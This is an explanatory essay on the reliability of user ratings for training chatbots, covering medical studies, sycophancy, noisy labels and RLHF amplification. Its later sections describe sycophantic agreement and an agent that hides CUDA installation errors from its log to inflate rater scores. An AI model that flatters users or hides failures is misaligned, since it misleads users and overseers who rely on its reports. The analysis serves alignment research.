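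Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. They compare each attempted hack to a bug report. The comparison works best when the hack gets in the user's way, as a broken tool call does. But Cursor discovered the clarifying questions by monitoring the edit rate, which it could do because edits are easy to count. A chatbot that learned to sound more certain than it should would please many users without changing any number that is as easy to monitor.

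### Which reply a reaction belongs to

All of these methods require working out what a reaction was about, a problem that researchers call credit assignment. Suppose a chatbot suggests three ways to fix a printer and the third works, but the user says thank you only after a fourth message wishing them luck. Software that attaches praise to the latest response will reward the fourth message instead of the fix. A thumbs-down may be about an earlier answer that wasted half an hour, or about the user's bad day. The surge of farewells at Meta may have been partly a failure of this kind, if people left hearts for the whole conversation and the reward model learned to associate them with its last words.

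Comparisons make the problem easier because a rater sees two responses to the same conversation, so the mood, the topic and the earlier replies are the same for both. Reactions from users lack this control. Han and colleagues tested how much it matters by randomly deleting one response from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining responses was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained in the standard way, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. However, every label in that dataset was a judgment of the response attached to it, so the experiment measured the effect of losing the pairs, not the effect of labels that reflect the user's mood or some other message.

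Random bad moods average out, but reactions also depend on the topic. Hearts at Meta clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a reward model can predict many of them from the conversation without using the response. This may account for part of its 85% success rate. The 0.95 correlation is more convincing on this point, because every version of the chatbot answered the same prompts, so differences in score could come only from the responses.

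Longer tasks make credit assignment harder. Feedback on Composer's suggested edits currently arrives within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. They think feedback will become rarer and clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. But each judgment will cover hundreds of steps, so it will be harder to tell which of them made the result good or bad.

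Written feedback helps identify what to change, as the token-by-token signal of Kleine Buening and colleagues does. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, add that one message can contain several reactions, some of which should apply more widely than others. In their example, a user corrects a fact, asks for a shorter answer, wants an analogy from the kitchen, and requests an unrelated poem. Their system splits the message into parts and uses a language model to sort them. A part is a "Fix" if every valid answer to the original question would have to satisfy it, and the system trains it into the model's default behaviour. The correction and the length limit are both Fixes. The analogy is a "Spec", an optional refinement that a separate component learns to apply only where it fits. The poem is "Null" and produces no update towards any new behaviour.

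This sorting would keep a request for vegan pasta from changing everyone's recipes. But the language model that sorts the feedback has to judge for itself whether a correction is true. If a user "corrects" an accurate warning about warfarin and the model accepts the correction, it labels the correction a Fix, and the system trains the error into the default answer for every user.

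## What a user's rating measures

A model trained on user feedback can only be as accurate as the users' judgment of its answers. This is not a problem for questions of taste, and if users can check an answer and do so, their approval should follow correctness. The difficulty is with answers that users cannot check. Much of the direct evidence on these comes from medicine, where researchers can ask doctors whether an answer was right and laypeople whether they believed it.

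### Medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients' questions. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, rating 56% high in accuracy and 44% low. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who had written the answers. The pairs were drawn from 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 written by doctors on the site.

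| | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Accurate AI answers scored a little higher than inaccurate ones in every row, but the differences in validity, trust and satisfaction were not statistically significant (p between 0.12 and 0.18). With 30 answers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it makes sense to assume the measured differences are real and work out how useful such ratings would be to a developer.

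Suppose a chatbot's answers are accurate 56% of the time, as GPT-3's were. If a reader calls an answer valid, the probability that it is accurate rises from 56% to 58%. If a reader calls it invalid, the probability that it is inaccurate rises from 44% to 67%. Approvals would therefore provide almost no information about accuracy. Rejections would provide a fair amount, but they would make up less than a tenth of ratings.

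These figures call for some caution because the category of inaccurate answers was loose. Physicians could answer "maybe" when information was debatable or depended on the situation, and an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as inaccurate even though no physician had called it wrong. The physicians also knew they were judging an AI. When six other physicians judged answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the answers counted as inaccurate may therefore have been decent, and readers may have had good reason to like them.

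The study also did not test whether readers could rank two answers to the same question, which training on ratings requires. GPT-3 answered each question only once, so the accurate and inaccurate answers were to different questions. The participants only imagined being the patient, whereas someone with the symptom might know more about it or be more eager for good news.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a larger test in which people had to use what a chatbot told them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, and 1,298 UK adults worked through up to two each. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions explained their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever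 they would normally use at home. Most people in that last group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. People with a chatbot chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

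A good part of this loss happened before anybody judged an answer, because users left out necessary information. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely. How people used the replies matters more for user feedback. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, usually alongside wrong ones. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct.

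Picking at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so the participants' own judgment added less than five percentage points, and some of that gain may have come from conditions they thought of themselves. People who have this much trouble picking out the right suggestion when they are trying to are unlikely to reward it reliably with a thumbs-up.

Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Lying down is sensible advice for an ordinary headache, so a person who did not already know the diagnosis could not have seen from the reply that it was dangerous.

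Some users steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and one appears to have deliberately withheld a detail to see whether the model's suggestions would fit it. Withholding a detail lets a user check part of an answer they otherwise couldn't, but a developer can't count on many users doing this.

The main results concern what participants concluded, and a person can reach a wrong conclusion from a chatbot they rate poorly. Participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, without the pain or fear that would make them concentrate. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models much weaker than today's. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. Training on feedback also depends on whether users notice the model's mistakes. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its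 users are no better at noticing the ones that remain, and they may have stopped looking.

The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They also did well on different scenarios than people did. A developer therefore can't measure how well users judge medical answers by simulating them with a language model.

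### Code that runs but is not safe

A user can check part of a program by running it, but this usually does not reveal security flaws. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people security-related programming tasks, with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Among those who used the assistant, people who trusted it less tended to write more secure code.

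This result is old, and the sample was small and included many students. Current assistants also write much better code than Codex, the model tested. The result is now more relevant to feedback than to security. If a developer had trained the model on these users' satisfaction, feedback from the most satisfied users would have reinforced the wrong behavior.

### What people go by instead

When people can't check an answer, they still form an opinion of it, and they have to base it on something.

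A user's rating may measure how easy the answer is to read. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, the largest difference between AI and doctors was in how well readers felt they understood the answer. The doctors on HealthTap wrote hastily. One reply about taping fingers for American football is full of typing errors, while GPT-3's version is tidy. Asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer may well seem more careful to a reader who knows nothing about lungs.

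Length is the usual suspect in studies of AI ratings, but it can't explain much here. The three groups of answers did not differ significantly in word count, in emotional tone or on a standard formula for reading ease. (The formula is based on the length of words and sentences, so it would not register typing errors or a muddled explanation.)

A chatbot's apparent confidence is another obvious cue, although the trials above give only anecdotal evidence for it. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, two seemed to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one reason given was that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

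Asking users how confident they are and giving more weight to the confident ones may not help. In another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and their confidence averaged close to 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. This is indirect evidence, since guessing an author is a different task from judging medical advice.

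People's ratings also depend on who they think wrote the answer. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) describes a pattern in earlier research, in which readers think highly of AI-written advice until they learn that AI wrote it. A third experiment by Shekar and colleagues partly fits this pattern. Readers rated the trustworthiness of accurate AI answers at 4.55 out of 5 when the answers were labelled as a doctor's and 4.10 when they were labelled as AI's. The doctor label did not significantly raise trust in the inaccurate answers, which may mean that readers sensed something wrong with them. For a developer training one chatbot, the label matters less than the other cues because every answer carries the same one. It can raise or lower all the ratings without changing which answer is rated highest.

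Users tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed existing data in which people had chosen between two chatbot replies, the kind of data developers use for RLHF. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though truthfulness also helped. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed a misconception to a correct one. The analysis of existing data was correlational, and a language model had labelled the features of each reply, so the exact ranking of the predictors is somewhat uncertain. A 2026 study in *Science* found that people still rated flattering chatbots more highly.

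In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared user messages that led to a praised chatbot reply with random messages, using 1,000 of each from two public collections. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic. In the examples they read, users tended to praise a model when it did not refuse an improper request. In one collection, LMSYS, where many people come to test models against each other, much of the praise came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. A developer who trained on that praise would be rewarding the model for breaking those rules.

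In the other collection, WildChat, users were mostly doing everyday tasks, and the replies they praised tended to follow the clearest and most demanding requests. So on one website praise can mean that the system solved a hard problem, while on another it can mean that the user wants the system to keep breaking the rules. Praise can also mean very little, since users sometimes politely thank a system after it has failed.

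### Patients and students

Hospitals and universities have collected ratings for much longer than AI companies have, and their raters can't judge the whole service either. Two well-known studies compared such ratings with later outcomes.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of American adults. The survey questions were largely about things a patient can judge, such as whether the doctor listened and explained things clearly. The most satisfied patients made fewer emergency department visits than the least satisfied, but they were more likely to enter hospital, spent more on prescription drugs, and were more likely to die in the following years.

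The study doesn't establish that doctors harm patients by pleasing them, for example by agreeing to drugs and procedures they don't need, although it became famous for suggesting that they may. The study was observational, and seriously ill people may see their doctors more often and come to value them more. The researchers adjusted for measures of health, but such measures never capture everything a doctor can see. The result does make it hard to believe that a high satisfaction score is enough to show that medical care was good.

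The evidence from teaching is stronger because the US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors in required introductory courses. Everyone in a course takes the same exam, and students then take required advanced courses that build on the introductory material. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) compared professors' ratings with their students' performance in the introductory and advanced courses. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better ratings, but those students tended to do worse in the advanced courses than students of lower-rated professors.

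One explanation is that some professors teach to the exam, which raises grades and makes students happy, while others teach a deeper understanding that only helps later. If so, the ratings would be accurate about the part of the teaching that students could observe. A military academy with a fixed curriculum is unusual, and the pattern may be weaker where students choose their courses or where later courses depend less on earlier ones. Grades in advanced courses are also only one measure of learning.

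A chatbot user has less time than a student or a patient to find out whether the help was good before rating it. A student has a whole semester with a professor and at least one exam before filling in the form, and a patient usually has some idea by the end of the year whether they feel better. The person who asked about warfarin and ibuprofen rated the reply within a minute of reading it.

### The dispute over complaints in real conversations

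Complaints should be considered separately, because users who object have at least noticed something. Researchers disagree about how much a developer can learn from complaints. Liu and colleagues called user feedback noisy and reported mixed results from training on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is good and the usual evaluation method is at fault.

Liu and colleagues annotated every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those that had written most of the logged replies, rewrite replies that users had complained about. It wrote one version using the complaint and another from scratch. On LMSYS, a reward model preferred the version informed by the complaint in only 19% of cases when given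 just the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint.

The first figure is easy to explain, because a judge who sees only the original request has no reason to give credit for fixing what the user complained about, such as a missing y-axis label on a chart. The second figure is harder to explain if complaints are useful feedback, because the judge could see what the user wanted and still showed little preference either way.

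The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten replies and had GPT-4 score the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench consists of 80 fairly short questions written by people for the purpose. WildBench consists of longer, harder requests from real users, of which they used 500. These are the scores with conversations from WildChat:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
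|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random replies, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised replies, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised replies, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, using the complaints gave the best scores for both models. On WildBench, it gave by far the worst scores of the trained versions, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. The researchers offer two explanations. Complaints may help only on easier tasks. Alternatively, because WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may stop following the instructions it is given.

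Most of Mistral's improvement over its original version came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, not from user feedback. The researchers also had to use an automatic detector to find the complaints. On their fully annotated conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the passages it flagged were not feedback. Some of the noise they attribute to users may therefore come from the detector's errors.

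Revisions made with the user's complaint in view fixed the problem more often than those made without it. But when a second AI judge compared the two revisions directly on the real conversations, it preferred the one made without the complaint, by 55% to 33% for the larger model and 52% to 35% for the smaller, with the rest ties. To examine the judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where the revision with the complaint had solved the problem and the other had not. In these cases, the judge picked the larger model's successful revision just 34% of the time.

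Their cleanest evidence comes from replies in which they planted errors, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential step. When the judge compared an original reply with its corrupted version, it picked the right one at least 96.6% of the time. But when it compared two full revisions by the larger model, only one of which had removed the error, it picked the correct one in 54.6% of 205 cases. The revisions differed in many ways besides the error, and those made without the complaint contained more changes of style, so the judge seems to have been swayed by polish, much as human readers are.

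This finding weakens any study that relies on AI judges to show that user feedback is useless. The judge's overall error rate is lower, because the 205 cases were selected as the difficult ones that the larger model could not repair unaided, but these are also the cases where feedback can add something.

The claim that users provide a reliable signal has weaker support. In the experiment with planted errors, even a bare "wrong" raised the larger model's success rate by about three points and the smaller one's by ten, but every complaint was true by construction. A real user can say "wrong" to a correct answer, and a model that looks for a mistake may then create one. A possible sign of this problem is that the bare "wrong" lowered the larger model's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6% when the planted error was a reversal of cause and effect.

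On real conversations, the judge checked only whether a revision addressed the user's complaint, so a model given the complaint already had the standard it would be graded against. The larger model's rise from 70% to 89% therefore doesn't show that the users were right.

The same flaw affects the 34% figure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues decided which revision should have won by using the judge that checked whether complaints had been addressed, and that judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations. In some of the supposed errors, the judge that compared the revisions may have correctly chosen an answer that ignored a bad complaint. It was not given the complaint, so it had no information about what the user wanted, but it could still detect a false statement.

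They also removed all praise from the data, so their results are not evidence for training on thumbs-ups and thank-yous, the kind of feedback for which the evidence from medicine is most worrying. They tested revisions, and they expect but have not shown that a model trained on complaints would benefit in the same way.

Both groups could be right about what they measured. Complaints contain information about what users want, and current AI judges are poor at giving credit for it. To test whether users are also right about facts, experts would have to review a sample of factual complaints and decide whether the user or the model was mistaken in each. Neither study did this, and it would be slow work. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators, including a specialist in code and mathematics, set aside 16 of 110 planted-error samples because they did not know the subject well enough.

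### Shoppers rating translations

People mostly need translations when they can't read the original, so their ratings can usually reflect whether a translation is clumsy but not whether it is faithful. A smooth translation that turned "cotton blend" into "pure cotton" would look good to them. A bilingual reader could catch the mistake, so the value of a rating depends on which languages the rater knows.

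Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to improve translation on eBay with ratings of one to five stars, but the ratings were too unreliable to yield significant improvements. Training instead on implicit feedback from shoppers who searched for products across languages improved both the search task and standard measures of translation quality.

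The star ratings could have been unreliable for several reasons. Some readers may not have known the source language, some may have been careless, and some may have rated the product instead of its translation. The search data probably worked better because shoppers know what they are looking for, so they can see when a bad translation of their query brings up the wrong products, even if they don't understand the other language.

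## Which errors more feedback removes and which it does not

More ratings would have helped eBay with careless shoppers, whose mistakes go in both directions and largely cancel out. Shoppers who did not know the source language would have remained a problem, because readers who cannot see an error all miss it in the same way. So a developer with millions of users needs to know what kind of mistakes they make as well as how many.

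### Random mistakes

Suppose that 60% of users approve of the right answer to a question and 40% approve of a wrong one, but a share ρ of them then hit the wrong button. If p is the share who really approve of an answer, the share of recorded approvals is

p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p.

The first ρ on the right is the same for both answers, so it cancels when we compare them, and the gap between their rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.3, the recorded rates are 54% and 46%, so the gap has fallen from 20 points to 8. The correct answer still has the higher rate, as it does for any ρ below one half. At exactly one half, the ratings contain no information.

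A smaller gap takes more ratings to detect. Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of ratings, so the number needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 6.25 at ρ = 0.3. In the example, a developer would need about 48 ratings of each answer before the gap was twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation). With the misclicks, the developer would need about 310, which a company with a popular chatbot can collect.

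Random label errors have much the same effect when training on pairs of answers. *ROPO* (2024) proves that random flips pull the preference that DPO learns towards one half without reversing it. If users really prefer one answer 80% of the time and 30% of the labels are flipped, the learned preference is 62%. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) finds that flipping a fraction ρ of the labels makes the estimation error about 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large, so at ρ = 0.3 it again takes about six times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

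A developer who knows the flip rate can also correct the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula

L_robust = [(1 − ρ) L(a, b) − ρ L(b, a)] / (1 − 2ρ),

where L(a, b) is the ordinary DPO loss when the label puts answer a above answer b. To see why it works, suppose a is the correct choice. The developer sees the correct label with probability 1 − ρ and the reversed one with probability ρ. Averaging L_robust over these two cases makes the L(b, a) terms cancel and leaves L(a, b), the loss on a clean label. The guide suggests that ρ lies between 0.05 and 0.2 for most human annotation. The correction does not restore the lost information, though, and a limited dataset still suffers. When *CompassDPO* (2026) tested several methods on safety data with up to 30% of the labels randomly flipped, all of them got worse, including those designed for noisy labels.

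These results assume that users misjudge right and wrong answers equally often, which is unlikely when they cannot check the answer. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, readers seldom rejected an accurate medical answer but usually accepted an inaccurate one, so approval was only 8 points higher for accurate answers. If that gap is real, enough ratings would confirm that accurate answers do better on average. But training needs the right ranking on each question, and with an average gap of 8 points, most users could still prefer the wrong answer on many questions.

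### Mistakes that users share

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority vote is when one of two answers is correct. If each of n voters independently picks the correct answer with probability p, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n.

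| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

If most people are wrong about a question, asking more of them makes the wrong result almost certain. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that all jury theorems assume an objectively correct answer, so they do not apply to questions of taste.

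Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found this effect among art professionals who estimated the prices of 20th-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel got it right only 10% of the time. Everyone on the panel knew that expensive works are rare, so they all leaned towards a low price for the same reason, and counting their votes counted that reason many times.

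Condorcet's calculation also requires raters' errors to be independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, one rater being wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this condition fails in courtrooms and in many expert panels because everyone judges from the same evidence. It probably fails for chatbot users too, because people who ask the same question tend to get similar replies, and an explanation that misleads one layperson is likely to mislead others.

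Suppose that on 70% of questions the reply gives readers a fair picture, and each reader judges it correctly 75% of the time. On the other 30% the reply is misleading, and each reader is right only 25% of the time. Overall, a reader is right 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60% of the time, the same as in the table. But a majority of 101 readers will almost always be right about the fair replies and wrong about the misleading ones, so it will be right about 70% of the time instead of 98%, and increasing the number of readers to a million would not raise the 70%.

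The larger group does better on average than the single reader. This fits the view of Dietrich and Spiekermann, who think it reasonable to conclude that larger groups are more reliable, but think that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified assumptions. On the misleading questions, however, accuracy has fallen from 25% to almost nothing. A developer who tested the system on a mixture of questions would see an improvement even though the advice about warfarin got worse.

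Shared mistakes can come from something other than the answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers one such source, the state raters are in when they judge. If something puts many raters in the same state, their errors are correlated and the reward model can learn them.

### Missing and false ratings

Most users never rate anything, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, 100,000 of them wrong, and users notice a fifth of the errors. Of the users who notice an error, 2% click thumbs-down. Users who notice no error are all satisfied, and 1% of them click thumbs-up.

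| | Right answers | Wrong, error noticed | Wrong, error not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 9,000 | 0 | 800 |
| Thumbs-down | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Users criticise 400 wrong answers and praise 800 wrong answers, even though dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond. Ten times as many users would criticise 4,000 and praise 8,000. A thumbs-up is very weak evidence that an answer is correct, because 8.2% of praised answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

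The thumbs-down are much more informative here, since every one marks a real error. This holds only if nobody objects to a right answer. Right answers are so much more common than wrong ones that even rare false objections matter. If users objected to one right answer in 45, that would add 20,000 false objections to the 20,000 genuine ones, and half of the thumbs-down would fall on right answers.

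Inverse propensity weighting is a standard statistical correction for missing responses. It weights each response by one divided by its propensity, which is the probability that someone in that situation responds. The response then also represents the people in the same situation who did not respond. In the example, a thumbs-down has a propensity of 0.02 and counts as 50 ratings, while a thumbs-up has a propensity of 0.01 and counts as 100. For the wrong answers, this gives 400 × 50 = 20,000 dissatisfied users and 800 × 100 = 80,000 satisfied ones, both of which are correct.

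Unfortunately, the correction also raises the approval rate of the wrong answers, from 67% in the raw ratings to 80% after weighting. The raw figure was lower only because users who noticed an error were more likely to respond. Weighting recovers the ratings that all users would have given, so it corrects for who responds but not for users' mistaken beliefs about the answers. Similarly, if people seldom leave a heart on an appropriate refusal because they dislike being refused, as may have happened at Meta, weighting would only measure their dislike more accurately.

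Weighting the responses is also hard to do well. The developer does not know whether a silent user was satisfied, so it cannot calculate from the feedback alone how often satisfied users respond. To estimate that, it would need something like a random sample of users whom it asked directly, nearly all of whom replied. No weight can represent a group that never responds, and large weights magnify chance variation in the few responses that arrive.

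Some developers count silence as a negative label, as Meta did with hearts, which only about 0.1% of its responses receive. In the example, this would give right answers an approval rate of 1% and wrong answers 0.8%, so right answers would stay ahead. But if the answers with unnoticed errors were slightly more pleasing, and 1.3% of their readers clicked thumbs-up rather than 1%, the rate for wrong answers would rise to 1.04%. Wrong answers would then be approved more often than right ones, even though users had noticed a fifth of the errors.

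Some users also give false feedback deliberately. This is more dangerous than random error because these users can all push a model in the same direction. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) bounds the damage, but only by assuming a limited number of false labels and a simplified model.

### What training does to a small shared error

Even a slight preference for a wrong answer can have a large effect once a developer trains on it. Take one question and write π_ref(y) for the starting probability of answer y, π(y) for its probability after training, and r(y) for its reward. With a KL penalty of weight β, training has reached its optimum when moving a little probability from one answer to another no longer raises the reward minus the penalty. At that point, r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] is the same for every answer, so

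π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives the right answer with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. Users slightly prefer the wrong answer, so it gets a reward of 0.6 and the right answer gets 0.5. After training, the odds of the wrong answer to the right one are (0.3/0.7) × e^(0.1/β).

| Penalty β | Probability of the wrong answer |
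|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.05 | 76% |
| 0.02 | 98% |

(The values of β mean something only relative to the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

The preference is slight. Suppose the reward model learned from pairs of answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such comparisons, people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), so a reward difference of 0.1 means that 52.5% of users prefer the higher-scoring answer. If that answer is wrong, training can still produce a model that gives it 98% of the time. More ratings would not prevent this, because they would only estimate the 0.1 difference more precisely.

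The same process amplifies even small preferences for the truth, which is one reason RLHF works. If the rewards were swapped, the right answer would reach 99.7% at β = 0.02.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. (They define β the other way up, so their formulas are converted here.) Let q be the share of undesirable answers before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the others. Training changes the share of undesirable answers by

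q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / [q m₁ + (1 − q) m₀].

The share therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the starting model almost always gives the right answer, the factor q(1 − q) is small, which offers some protection. With the same rewards as before, a wrong answer that starts at 1% reaches 2.7% at β = 0.1 but 60% at β = 0.02, so a model that starts out accurate can still go wrong if β is small enough.

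The result also depends on how rewards vary among the wrong answers, because the exponential weights the highest rewards most heavily. Suppose every right answer has a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten wrong answers have 0.4 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, has 0.8. The wrong answers then average only 0.44. Light training, at β = 1, reduces the share of wrong answers from 30% to 29%. Heavier training raises it to 50% at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.02 the model gives the persuasive wrong answer almost every time. A developer who tried only light training would conclude that the ratings favoured accuracy.

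Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's correct answer. For each resulting prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then generated several replies to each prompt and picked the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and reduced it on prompts where the reward was higher for correction.

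The reward models therefore favoured the truth on most of these prompts. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree, so ordinary replies might differ less clearly. But the experiment supports the theory's main prediction that the direction of the original preference determines whether optimisation helps or harms.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. A user who expressed a misconception in the prompt is likely to prefer a reply that matches it, while an independent rater may not share the misconception. If they are right, the bias is strongest in products that train on their own users' ratings, because the raters always wrote the prompts.

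One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing such agreement can be calculated. In the example where the wrong answer earns 0.6 and the correct one 0.5, it would be 0.1, which makes the two rewards equal. Applying the penalty requires a detector for agreement, which may make mistakes. It also requires knowing which beliefs are false, and the users who hold those beliefs cannot provide that information.

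### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the calculations so far, users simply happened to prefer a wrong answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show how reasonable raters can come to do so because they see only part of what a system did. In their model, a rater sees some evidence, such as a log of the system's actions, and forms a belief about what happened. If B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to events s after seeing evidence o, and G(s) is the true score of those events, the apparent score of the evidence is

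Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all possible events s.

The rater prefers whichever evidence has the higher apparent score, apart from some random error. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it trains the system to maximise the apparent score.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a software agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can run the second installation in a way that hides any error message.

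| What happened | What the log shows | True score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installed the driver and stopped | Driver installed | 1 |
| Both installations succeeded | Both installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, with the error shown | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, with the error hidden | Driver installed | −5 |

(The paper leaves the extra penalty for hiding an error open. It is 1 here.)

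When the rater can see from the log only that the driver is installed, they cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely, the log's apparent score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, which is better than the −4 for a visible error. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that shows errors has an average true score of 3.5, and an agent that hides them has 3. But their average apparent scores are 3.5 and 5.4, so training favours hiding errors unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

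Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A system shows it if its apparent score is higher than a reference system's and raters overestimate its results by more on average. The definition does not require intent.

More suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 30% of the time, so the best choice is to install the driver and stop, which has a true score of 1. A rater who thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely gives the resulting log an apparent score of −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown has a true and apparent score of 0.5. Training therefore favours trying, despite the lower true score, because the log then proves to the rater that nothing is hidden. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where raters underestimate the system's results less than they would the reference system's, but the true results are worse. In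 another of their examples, an agent fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation succeeded.

They prove that these failures are hard to avoid when the same events always produce the same evidence and training finds the system with the best apparent score. If that system is not truly the best, and the truly best system has a lower apparent score, the trained system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one.

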